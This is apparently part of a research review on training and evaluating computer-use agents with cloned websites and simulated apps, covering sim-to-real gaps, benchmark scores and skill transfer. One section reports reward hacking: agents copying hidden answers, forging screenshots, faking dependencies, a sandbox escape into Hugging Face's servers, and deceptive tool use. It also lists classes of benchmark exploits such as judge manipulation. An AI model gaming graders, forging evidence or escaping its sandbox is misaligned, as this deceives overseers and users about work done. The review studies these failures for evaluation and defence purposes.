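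### What clones leave out

Even a perfect grader measures only how well the agent does on the clone. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to build 94 imitation web applications for training agents. One model researches the real product and writes a specification, and a second writes the code. A third tries every button and field and reports any difference from the specification until the clone matches it. The third model never compares the clone with the live application, so this check won't reveal any feature the first model overlooked.

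Wang and colleagues say their clones omit sign-in, connections to other companies' services, network delays, rate limits and rare server failures. The data are also artificial. A task can start with an empty inbox or a huge backlog of email, and nobody except the agent can change the inbox.

In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues copied 11 popular websites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail. The agent starts signed in, faces no CAPTCHAs, and sees fixed prices, dates and availability. Researchers can turn on simulated delays and errors. *WebForge* reports that WebArena's clones have no pop-ups or cookie notices.

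| Missing from some clones | What a live site might do |
|---|---|
| Sign-in | Ask for a code sent to the user's phone |
| Bot checks | Show a CAPTCHA or block the agent |
| Advertisements and cookie notices | Cover the button that the agent needs |
| Delays and server failures | Load half the page, or lose a form |
| Changing data | Sell the last room while the agent compares prices |
| Outside services | Send the agent to another company's payment page |
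| Layout changes | Move a menu that the agent used last week |

Most of these omissions probably make agents look better than they are, but how much better depends on how people use the agent. The clone's missing sign-in page doesn't matter if the user signs in before handing over the browser, but if the agent has to create accounts by itself, a test without sign-in or CAPTCHAs is weak evidence of whether it will succeed.

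Clones can also have unintended obstacles. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that rate limits on WebArena's own sites stopped agents from completing tasks. Tasks on a clone can also be hard without logins or CAPTCHAs. The benchmark from Garg and colleagues has neither, yet the best model when it was published, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed only 41% of the tasks.

### Realism, reproducibility and scale

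Adding every missing obstacle would make a benchmark more realistic but harder to repeat and maintain. *WebForge* describes a "trilemma" between realism, reproducibility and scale. Live websites are realistic, but changes to them eventually break the tasks. Clones avoid this problem by staying the same, but they lack the clutter of the live web. With either approach, people usually have to write and check each task, which limits how many a benchmark can have.

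Agents are also harder to grade on live sites. The developer of a clone can read its database to see what the agent changed, but can't do this on somebody else's website. Tests on live sites therefore often rely on people or models to judge a record of the run. *WebForge* cites a study in which GPT-4o, as a judge, agreed with people only 68% of the time.

The proposed solution is to build clones automatically. One language model plans a task, a second builds a small website for it, and a third adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and delays. A fourth follows the planned solution in a real browser, and the software keeps the task only if the solution works within 50 actions. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. Each site is a set of files that runs without a server, so every agent gets the same site. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.9%, the highest of the models tested.

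This largely solves reproducibility and scale. The claim that it also solves realism is less convincing, because the added clutter follows a list of rules and nobody compared its frequency with that on live sites. A site without a server can also only simulate losing a form halfway through submission or selling a room to another customer. *WebForge* argues that clean clones overstate how robust agents are, which is plausible, but its main results don't compare the same sites with and without the clutter. The experiments that added interruptions to Android tasks, described in the first section, are better evidence, although the researchers chose how often to interrupt.

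### Do scores differ between cloned and live sites?

The obvious way to test whether a clone overstates or understates ability is to give one agent the same tasks on the clone and on the live site, with the same grader. The best-known comparisons don't do this, and they are easy to misread.

The developers of Browser Use, a web agent, reported a score of about 90% on WebVoyager, but the agent scored 30% on Online-Mind2Web. Both benchmarks use live websites, so the 60-point drop can't be explained by the agent leaving a simulator. People checked the results on Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136 sites to WebVoyager's 15. *WebForge* attributes the inflated score to the narrow range of tasks in WebVoyager, and stricter grading on Online-Mind2Web may also have contributed to the drop. The choice of tasks and grader can therefore change a score by more than most estimates of the sim-to-real gap,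 even when every site is real.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared benchmark rankings with users' opinions. Each user set up a virtual Windows or Ubuntu computer, optionally with their own files or websites, and wrote a task. Two anonymous agents then attempted the task on identical machines, and the user chose the better one and judged whether each had succeeded. After filtering, 2,201 votes on 12 agents remained.

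The agents ranked differently with users than on OSWorld. Among five agents ranked on both, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with users and third on OSWorld. Users judged 52.3% of its attempts successful, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5, a more general model.

The tasks and the judges changed more than the environment did. The virtual computers run on an extended version of OSWorld's own software, so the changed order should not be credited to a more realistic environment. When Wang and colleagues split 1,000 of the tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, the agents ranked differently in the two groups, which suggests that the choice of tasks explains part of the difference. The tasks may not be typical of everyday work, since about three-quarters of the users were paid participants who had to think of something to ask.

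Neither comparison can therefore measure how many points an agent loses when it moves from a clone to the live site. But they do show that even a benchmark with a fairly realistic environment can predict poorly which agent people will prefer.

### Where OSWorld scores stand

Agents have nearly exhausted the older version of OSWorld, while scores on the newer one are rising quickly:

| Version | Agent | Tasks completed | Partial credit |
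|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | – |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | – |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, at launch | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, August release | Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, modified by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline set | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3% |

The first two rows are from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results. The August results for *OSWorld 2.0* are from Steel.dev, which collects scores that companies publish. The last row is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which also lists 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

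The two columns of scores show task completion and partial credit. According to Epoch AI, an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, while partial credit is the average share of checkpoints passed. Claude Fable 5.2's 89.3% is partial credit, not the share of tasks it completed. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% in partial credit but completed fewer than half of the tasks. For someone who needs a visa application submitted, the completion rate is usually the more relevant score.

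GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0* also includes partial credit, according to Steel.dev, and covers only the "offline" subset, which presumably leaves out tasks that need the live internet. On the offline set of OSWorld 2.1, the same model scores 79.5%. Since the model's name is unchanged, the extra 7 points probably reflect changes to the benchmark or to how the companies ran it, rather than a better agent. Such changes may also explain part of the apparent progress from *OSWorld 2.0* to 2.1.

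Smaller changes to the set-up also affect scores. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 49.3% in partial credit on *OSWorld 2.0* when it made one tool call at a time, and 54.8% when it could send several at once. R&D World notes that Anthropic's newer OSWorld figures reflect a repaired zoom tool and a higher limit on how much text the model can produce. A broken zoom tool lowers an agent's score even though neither the desktop nor the model is at fault.

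### Harder tasks or more faithful environments?

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but 20.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*, and the two benchmarks differ in many ways. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are much longer, involve more programs (2.4 on average instead of 1.35), and use messier documents, and new messages can arrive while the agent is working. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the older benchmark was unrealistic or that the newer one measures what agents can really do.

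Length alone could explain most of the drop. Most tasks in the original OSWorld are short, and Epoch AI estimates that only about 12% need more than 20 steps. On average, agents took about 30 steps on the old tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 tool calls on the new ones, which is nearly 11 times as many. If an agent has an 83.5% chance of getting through each stretch of 30 steps, and the stretches are independent, its chance of getting through a whole new task is

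0.835^(318/30) ≈ 0.15

That is 15%, lower than the 20.6% Claude Opus 4.8 achieved. The calculation is crude, because agents can recover from mistakes and some stretches are harder than others. But it shows that the drop would be unsurprising even if the two environments were equally realistic.

*OSWorld 2.0* is more realistic than the original OSWorld in some ways, since messages arrive mid-task and mistakes carry over from one program to another. But it is further from the live web because it uses self-hosted sites, partly to avoid the changing layouts and bot checks that caused problems for the original's browser tasks. Most of the tasks also came from trained annotators who learned the software from tutorials and documentation, and only a small fraction came from interviews with practitioners.

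A researcher could separate the effect of task difficulty from that of the environment's fidelity by keeping the tasks fixed and changing one feature of the environment at a time. Both the mid-task messages in *OSWorld 2.0* and the optional delays in *REAL* could be varied this way. If an agent completed 40% of a set of tasks with the delays off and 30% with them on, the 10-point difference would measure the effect of the delays, but not how often live sites are that slow.

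## How do agents exploit the quirks of a simulated environment?

Reward hacking is earning a point by exploiting how a test measures success. For example, an agent that has to order a replacement filter from a cloned online shop might find the grader's list of expected orders, or write a false confirmation where the grader checks for one. Ordering the wrong filter is an ordinary failure, and if the grader rejects a correct order over a formatting detail, the grading is faulty. An undeserved pass isn't always reward hacking either. A program that returns only empty replies can pass tau-bench's impossible tasks without searching for a loophole (see "Do cloned websites and virtual desktops overstate or understate ability?").

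Evidence of reward hacking comes from auditors who build exploits to expose weak benchmarks, from models that find exploits unprompted during tests, and from training runs that rewarded an exploit. An auditor's exploit shows that cheating is possible, but researchers have to examine agents' own runs to find out how often agents cheat.

### Exploits built by an auditor

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack benchmarks. The agent maps how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, then searches the code for known kinds of flaw. It then writes an exploit and revises it to score as high as possible without solving any tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official software and use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent.

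BenchJack produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks it audited, which cover programming, websites, desktops and command-line work. On nine of them, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving a single task. The audit found 219 flaws in eight classes:

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can change files or programs that the grader uses |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the expected answers while it works |
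| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text supplied by the agent as a program |
| Judge manipulation | The agent's answer includes instructions that sway a model acting as grader |
| Weak text matching | An answer passes because the expected words appear somewhere in it |
| Gaps in grading logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered |
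| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require |

WebArena's main flaws were that agents could access the expected answers and that its grader used weak text matching. An agent could look up the expected answer to a question about an online shop and pass without visiting the shop, because the answer would be correct. OSWorld's main flaw was that its grader relied on output that the agent could alter.

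The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how vulnerable it is. Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can invalidate the whole score. Published scores may still be accurate even if an exploit can earn a near-perfect score, because agents that attempt the tasks as intended may never use it.

### Can developers repair the flaws?

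Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again. The patches blocked almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: WebArena, OSWorld, AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of patching and re-auditing, the share was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

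The benchmarks that were hard to fix tended to have deeper design problems, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. Separating the two requires a redesign, because a patch can close only one route between them.

"Fully patched" means BenchJack could no longer find an exploit. The attacker and the defender both ran on Claude Code, so they may have missed the same flaws. The hackable share also doesn't show whether a stricter grader still accepts all correct work. This matters for WebArena because its grader already rejected some correct work.

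### Exploits that models find during tests

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The 13 models worked with files and terminal commands, not screens, on jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs. Their instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Software recorded every command and flagged actions such as reading the grader's files, changing a test, or inventing the output of a skipped step.

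In one task, the agent has to find certain record numbers in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 noticed a file containing the finished list and copied the list from it, using only two calls. The answer was correct, so a grader that checked only the answer would have given it full marks.

The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, but its share was only 0.6%. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly to imitate good answers, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks.

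This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the rest of the models' later training also differed. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to a high exploit rate. Thaman says it was part of the training of the Claude 4.5 models, which took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. Ability doesn't explain the difference, since Claude Opus 4.5 completed slightly more tasks than o3, which had an exploit rate of 11.8%.

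Agents took shortcuts more often when tasks were harder. When Thaman increased the honest work required but left the same shortcuts available, the shortcut rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a change too small to be reliable alone, and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. In multi-step workflows, the rate rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agents couldn't check. A low shortcut rate on short tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on long ones.

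Restricting file access, checking each step and protecting the grader reduced the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The 6.5% rate depends on which shortcuts were available, so it doesn't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

### Forged evidence on a desktop

Similar behaviour occurs in computer-use tasks. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 tasks that require both a graphical desktop and a command line. In one task, the agent has to spot a fault on a monitoring dashboard, edit a configuration file and return to the dashboard to check the repair. A grader model inspects the files, screenshots and record of the agent's actions, and gives no credit if it finds strong evidence of forgery.

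Li and colleagues examined 1,735 failed runs by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed 35.2% of them to reward hacking. Half of those reward-hacking runs involved a synthesized image, such as a picture drawn by a program and presented as a screenshot. The agents had instructions not to fabricate evidence and could report a part of the task as skipped, but a convincing forgery would have scored higher than a skipped part.

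GPT-5.5 passed 61 tasks (53.5%) when the grader saw only the finished work, and 38 (33.3%) when it saw the whole record. Not all of that drop is due to cheating, because the grader with the whole record also scores how well the agent used its tools and followed instructions. The reward-hacking category also includes using the command line where the task required the graphical interface. A user might not mind that, but an agent that invents a screenshot of a working dashboard could leave the user with a broken website.

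Agents can also fake software that they were supposed to install. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested agents that set up programming projects and found that they sometimes replaced a missing software package with a fake, in effect building a mock tool to pass their own test. Telling them not to do this helped but didn't stop it, and some broke a rule they had just quoted. The samples were small.

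Attempts to exploit an environment don't always work. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent that accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It guessed that the grader would check only the final state, so it made placeholder files and wrote the expected table by hand, but it scored zero.

*Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad* describes a far more serious case, in which two OpenAI models escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There they accessed the test's solutions in Hugging Face's production database.

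### Exploits that appear in training

Training can make a rare exploit common. If an agent attempts a hard task 16 times, fails 15 times without cheating and passes once by copying a hidden answer, a method that reinforces the best attempts will reinforce the copying. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

The clearest examples come from programming. Developers often build training tasks from already fixed bugs, and the fix may remain in the project's saved history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found such fixes, or leftover copies of the finished code, during both training and testing. This works only because the task recreates an old problem, whereas a programmer working on a new bug has no existing fix to copy.

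Such copying can noticeably raise a published score. The model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench, but according to Wang and colleagues, about a quarter of its correct answers came from the project history.

Developers now look for these leaks before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a dedicated "hack agent" that found many exploits the developers' clean-up had missed. The developers repeated the process until the agent found no more. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that removing known leaks isn't enough, because an agent may find another route to the answer, so it adds a monitor that lowers the reward for suspicious attempts.

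One trick learned in training reached users. OpenAI says a bug rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tool, so the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours in GPT-5.1 Thinking. However, the bug was in the reward rather than in the behaviour of a simulated tool.

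There seem to be no published cases of agents learning an action that works only in the simulator when training on cloned sites or model-played tools. The risk is plausible, since training like PhGPO's could reward bad calls if the simulator accepted them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, also warns that a model-played environment drifts from reality when an agent explores situations that the model's training didn't cover.

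### An agent that did well with only one customer

The closest example is *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trained two copies of a customer-service agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer. The model's temperature setting was 0.1 for one copy, which made the customer's wording predictable, and 1.0 for the other, which made it more varied.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward and learned faster. The researchers then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The first agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, and the second agent eventually overtook it. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the first agent's score didn't fall.

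The researchers call this "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent learned phrases that drew extra hints from the simulated customer, though they give no example. The reward depended on the contents of a database, so the agent couldn't earn it just by getting the customer to agree. The agent may have learned to obtain hints, which would be an exploit, or it may have become so used to one customer's wording that it misunderstood another's, which would be ordinary overfitting. Either would hurt the agent outside training.

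In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers trained a model to make plans in simulated rule systems, then tried to test whether it had found real loopholes or just learned what the simulator scored highly. They showed it 441 pairs of plans and asked which plan in each pair the simulator would score higher. It couldn't reliably tell, which is some evidence that it wasn't exploiting the simulator. But a model can learn a habit that raises its score without being able to predict how the simulator will score a given plan.

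### Why is an exploit of the environment harder to notice?

Suppose the customer ordering the filter leaves the postcode out of the delivery address. The real shop refuses an order without a postcode, so a careful agent looks it up or asks for it. The cloned shop accepts the order anyway. After enough training on the clone, an agent may stop looking for missing postcodes, because looking takes extra steps and earns no extra reward.

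If the agent had cheated the grader by writing a false confirmation, anyone who opened the clone's database would find no order. The order with the missing postcode is in the database, and it matches the agent's report and the grade, so the problem would show up only in the real shop. A monitor that checks for suspicious actions would find only an agent filling in a form. BenchJack isn't designed to find this problem either, because it searches for ways to score without doing the task, and here the agent has done the task as the clone defines it.

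The agent's reasoning may not reveal the exploit either. In Thaman's tests, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, such as saving time. But an agent that has never had a form rejected may not "know" that it is exploiting anything, so it would have nothing to justify, unlike an agent that excuses misconduct because the site is fake (see "Do agents behave differently when they think the environment is simulated?").

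*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising results from AI research. It similarly distinguishes systems that satisfied a badly chosen reward from systems that broke constraints their developers thought the environment imposed.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical definition of the second problem. Let V be an agent's average score. A simulator is exploitable if there are two ways of behaving, A and B, such that

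V_sim(A) > V_sim(B) but V_real(B) > V_real(A)

Suppose agents that skip the postcode complete 95% of orders on a clone of a shop's website and 40% in the real shop, while agents that look it up complete 90% on the clone and 85% in the real shop. Training on the clone would favour the agents that skip the postcode, even if every grade were correct.

The paper proves that if agents can choose from a broad enough range of behaviours, a simulator will rank at least one pair of behaviours in the opposite order from reality, unless it ranks them all exactly as reality does or scores them all the same. Even if the agent is restricted to a short list of behaviours, there may be no imperfect simulator that avoids these reversals. For rewards, a short list normally does allow an imperfect substitute that avoids them. The proof doesn't show how much harm a reversal does or whether training will find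 it. The paper also shows that the possible loss stays within a chosen limit if the task is short enough.

Training makes small faults more serious because it searches for whatever scores well. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) makes this point about robots trained in learned simulators. A quirk that affects one test episode in a thousand hardly changes a benchmark score, but over millions of training episodes an agent may find it and learn to rely on it.

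A better grader doesn't solve this problem, because even one that read the cloned shop's database perfectly would find a valid order. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) trained agents on generated copies of applications and argues that reading the program's internal state prevents the reward hacking that occurs when a model judges screenshots. The evidence is thin, because agents trained with the two kinds of grader scored 42.28% and 41.61% on real applications, a difference of one task if the test had 149.

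A developer can instead make the clone stricter. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 websites with a language model and found an average of 12.4 defects in each. Repairs raised the share of tasks that were possible from 48.6% to 94.8%. In the repaired sites, an action such as submitting an order changes the database only if it meets the stated conditions. Otherwise, the software records a violation and reduces the agent's reward.

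That would stop the agent from skipping the postcode, but only if the generated description of the site included a rule requiring one.

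## Does skill learned in simulated software carry over to real software?

An agent that practises on a copy of an online shop may pick up bad habits, such as ignoring a missing postcode, but it also learns to use search boxes, filters and order forms. Several groups have trained agents on copies of websites or apps and tested them on the live versions, where the training usually improved their performance. Most of these tests involve looking up public information, so they are weak evidence about whether the training also helps agents log in, pay or change an account.

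### From a website to a training set

Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, describe a complete pipeline:

1. A coding agent based on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a real website and writes a working copy, including the server code and the database. It then uses the copy in a browser and fixes the bugs it finds.
2. A language model writes about 50 tasks for the site, each with a program that checks the result. On the copy of apartments.com, one task is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the first one. The program runs the same search directly on the site's data, which confirms that the task is possible and supplies the expected answer, "Reed-Hill Apartments".
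3. The agent being trained attempts the task in a browser, with no access to the program or the database.
4. The program checks the result and marks the episode as a success or a failure.
5. The successful episodes become training data.

Building a site and its tasks takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average. The coding agent failed on 39 of 136 sites, often because it left out something basic, such as the script that starts the server. Training used the other 97.

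Reviewers of a sample of about 30 tasks found that 90% of the tasks were possible but only 76% of the checks gave the right verdict. Wrong verdicts usually occurred because resetting the database filled it with new random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Chae and colleagues say that running the checking program again fixes this. A wrong verdict can lead to a correct episode being discarded or to the agent being trained to copy an incorrect one.

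### Copying successes or reinforcing them

For the last step, Chae and colleagues use rejection fine-tuning, which discards the failed episodes and trains the model to imitate the rest. Reinforcement learning could be used instead and would also make use of the failures, but they leave it to future work.

*GUI-GENESIS* and *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) do use reinforcement learning. As in Lyu and colleagues' training with model-played tools, the software compares the reward for each attempt at a task, r, with the average for a group of attempts. In its simplest form, the advantage of attempt i out of n is

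A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

Suppose the agent tries to book a table five times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.4, so each success has an advantage of 0.6 and each failure has an advantage of −0.4. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all five attempts succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task in that round, so the most useful training tasks are ones the agent completes some of the time.

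### Do the gains reach live websites?

Chae and colleagues tested two small models on 220 of the 300 live-website tasks in Online-Mind2Web, leaving out 80 on sites with problems such as blocking agents. Training on cloned websites raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B from 13.18% to 20.45% (29 tasks to 45) and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 11.36% to 24.55% (25 tasks to 54). The training excluded the test sites, so the models must have learned something that applies to websites in general.

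Training Llama on a large collection of existing recordings raised its score to 24.09%, one task fewer than training on clones, though the researchers suspect that the collection overlapped with the test. The same recordings made Qwen slightly worse.

Chae and colleagues also argue that the sim-to-real gap is much smaller for websites than for robots if the copy faithfully reproduces the site's functions, which is difficult to do. Their experiment on mastering a single site doesn't test whether copies of real sites meet that condition, because they trained agents on copies of WebArena's sites and tested them on the originals, which are also simulated.

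### Practising on a copy of the test site

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practising on a copy of a website improves a model's performance on the real site. The researchers built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, using a coding agent, recordings of people at work and several rounds of human review. GPT-5.4 then performed tasks on the replicas, and the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate its best episodes.

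The control was the same model trained on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, just enough for it to operate the test software. Both models then attempted WebVoyager tasks on the four live sites. The last column shows Fara1.5-9B, which the researchers trained on their full collection of data:

| Live site | Control | With replicas | Fara1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
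| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| **Combined** | **73.4%** | **83.4%** | **89.8%** |

Training on the replicas helped on all four live sites, even though these had different layouts, advertisements, delays and changing content. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site, so the combined gain is roughly 17 tasks, and the gain on Allrecipes is only about two.

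The control doesn't show why the replicas helped. The second model had both more training data and data from the right sites, so the same number of episodes on replicas of four other sites might have helped just as much. The model also learned by copying GPT-5.4, so it had less chance to discover quirks of the replicas than an agent trained by reinforcement learning would have.

The main reason to build replicas is to let agents practise actions that are unsafe on a live site, such as sending email. Awadallah and colleagues built six more environments for this purpose, including a mailbox and a calendar. Fara1.5-9B completed 71.8% of new tasks in them, compared with 18.8% for an earlier model trained only on the open web. But Fara1.5-9B had trained in the same six environments, so the result doesn't show that it could manage a real mailbox. The evidence that skills transfer comes from public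 sites, where replicas are least needed.

### Practising on copies or on real apps

*GUI-GENESIS* compares training agents on simulated copies of apps with training them on the real apps. Its tasks involve WeChat mini-apps, which are small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging app and provide services such as food delivery. An agent first attempted each of 969 training tasks in the real app. A language model then used the screenshots and actions from each attempt to write a small web app that supports only that task.

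The researchers trained one agent on the real apps and two on the copies, then tested all of them on 149 new tasks in real apps, with people judging success. They also tested the agents on generated copies of the same 149 tasks:

| Practice | Score on real apps | Tasks completed | Score on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.91% | 55 | 38.93% |
| Real apps, graded by a model | 40.94% | 61 | 44.30% |
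| Copies, graded by a model | 41.61% | 62 | 47.65% |
| Copies, graded by a program | 42.28% | 63 | 48.99% |

The 42.28% and 40.94% scores differ by only two tasks, although the paper presents the best result as simulation outperforming reality. An agent could easily gain or lose two tasks on a retest. The margin of error for a score near 40% on 149 tasks is about 8 percentage points either way, so even the eight-task gain over the starting model could be partly luck.

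The results suggest that practice on copies worked about as well as practice on real apps, and was much faster and cheaper. Each action took 0.42 seconds on the copies, compared with 4.81 seconds on the real apps. The researchers estimate that one round of training on 1,000 real-app tasks would cost more than $28,000, mostly to rent phones, while generating all the copies cost about $302. Making the copies still requires some access to the real apps, because the first step is to record an agent using them.

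### How much of the gain carries over?

The same table shows how much of the improvement in simulation survives in real apps. If ψ_s and ψ_r are again the simulated and real scores, the share that carries over is

[ψ_r(trained) − ψ_r(start)] / [ψ_s(trained) − ψ_s(start)]

After training, the agent trained on copies with program grading completed 15 more tasks on the copies and 8 more in the real apps. The ratio of real to simulated improvement is (42.28 − 36.91) / (48.99 − 38.93), or about 0.53, so a developer who watched only the simulated score would have expected nearly twice the real improvement. The agent's sim-to-real gap grew from 2.0 points to 6.7. The ratio is rough because there were so few tasks, and some of the difference may arise because programs graded the copies and people graded the real apps.

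*MobileGym* (2026) reports smaller gaps for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in simulated phone apps. Scores in simulation and on a real phone differed by 1.7 points before training and 3.8 points after. The test had 59 tasks, so the gaps were about one and two tasks. The researchers left out 189 tasks that the agent consistently failed in simulation, since there was no improvement to carry over. They call the result an existence proof, meaning it shows that transfer is possible but not how often to expect it.

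### Clones compared with live websites

The largest comparison is in *WebHarbor*. Its 57 contributors spent about five months building clones of 153 websites. Coding agents wrote the code, and people checked the results. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,288 tasks from 123 of the clones and kept the other 30 for testing.

They compared it with OpenWebRL-4B, a model trained on 2,102 tasks across 704 live websites by a team that included several of the same researchers. Both models started from the same checkpoint and were trained with the same reinforcement learning method, with GPT-4.1 judging whether each episode had succeeded.

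| Test | Grader | Starting model | Trained on live sites | Trained on clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, live | Model | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, live | Model | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena, simulated | Program | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| *WebHarbor*, simulated | Program | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |
| *WebHarbor*, simulated | Model | 35.5% | 25.7% | 41.5% |

On live websites, the model trained on clones did better than the one trained on live sites. It also seems to have learned general skills, since it improved about as much on unfamiliar sites as on mostly familiar ones. It scored 21.0 points higher than the starting model on WebVoyager, which has 15 sites, none of them in its training set. The gain was 23.4 points on Online-Mind2Web, where it had trained on clones of most of the sites but with different tasks.

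The comparison between the two trained models is less certain. The WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web scores for the starting model and OpenWebRL-4B come from OpenWebRL's own paper, and the websites may have changed between the two tests. The scores also exclude episodes invalidated by a CAPTCHA or similar obstacle. In the *WebHarbor* experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. If those all counted as failures, a score of 70.4% on the rest would become about 44%. The lower figure is closer to what a user would get from an agent that can't get past bot detection.

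The gains also depend heavily on how success is graded. Training on clones added more than 20 points on live sites, where a model judged success. On simulated sites, where a program checked the result, it added 2.7 points on WebArena and 0.9 on *WebHarbor*, or about three tasks out of 306. When a model judged those same 306 tasks, the gain was 6 points.

One possible explanation is that the agent learned partly to write answers that a model judge accepts, because GPT-4.1 both supplied the training reward and graded WebVoyager. The model trained on live sites had the same kind of reward, and it scored below the starting model on the program-checked tests. Another possible explanation is that the tests contain different kinds of tasks. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that were valid for all three agents, 128 were information look-ups, whereas many of the simulated tasks require the agent to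 log in and change something. The published results can't separate the two explanations. People could grade a sample of the live episodes, as they did for *GUI-GENESIS*.

The clones were also easier than the live sites. Four other agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on clones of WebVoyager's sites than on the live versions, but ranked in the same order on both. Part of the difference arose because changes to the live sites had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks out of date. The clones also replace some difficult features, such as interactive maps and live prices, with simpler or static versions.

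### Does repairing the clones improve training?

Generated sites often have faults that a coding agent overlooks. In a trial of 26 clones for *WebHarbor*, people found visual defects in 13 and broken or shallow features in 14. Human review can fix these faults, but each site needed two or three rounds of one to two hours.

Zhang and colleagues, who repaired generated sites automatically in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, measured how much the repairs help an agent learn. They used a very small model, with fewer than 10 million parameters, that reads a page's code instead of looking at the screen. They trained versions of it on the sites before and after repair, then tested them on three outside benchmarks:

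| Benchmark | Unrepaired sites | Repaired sites | Repaired sites and partial rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 180 tasks | 12.4% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 29.6% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| MiniWoB++ | 38.9% | 48.5% | 55.4% |

The full method repairs the sites and also rewards the agent for partial progress, such as filling in a form correctly before submitting it. Together, these changes added 6.2 to 16.5 points. With a reward only at the end of the task, the repaired sites added 2.3 to 9.6 points, and the smallest of these gains is within the margin of error.

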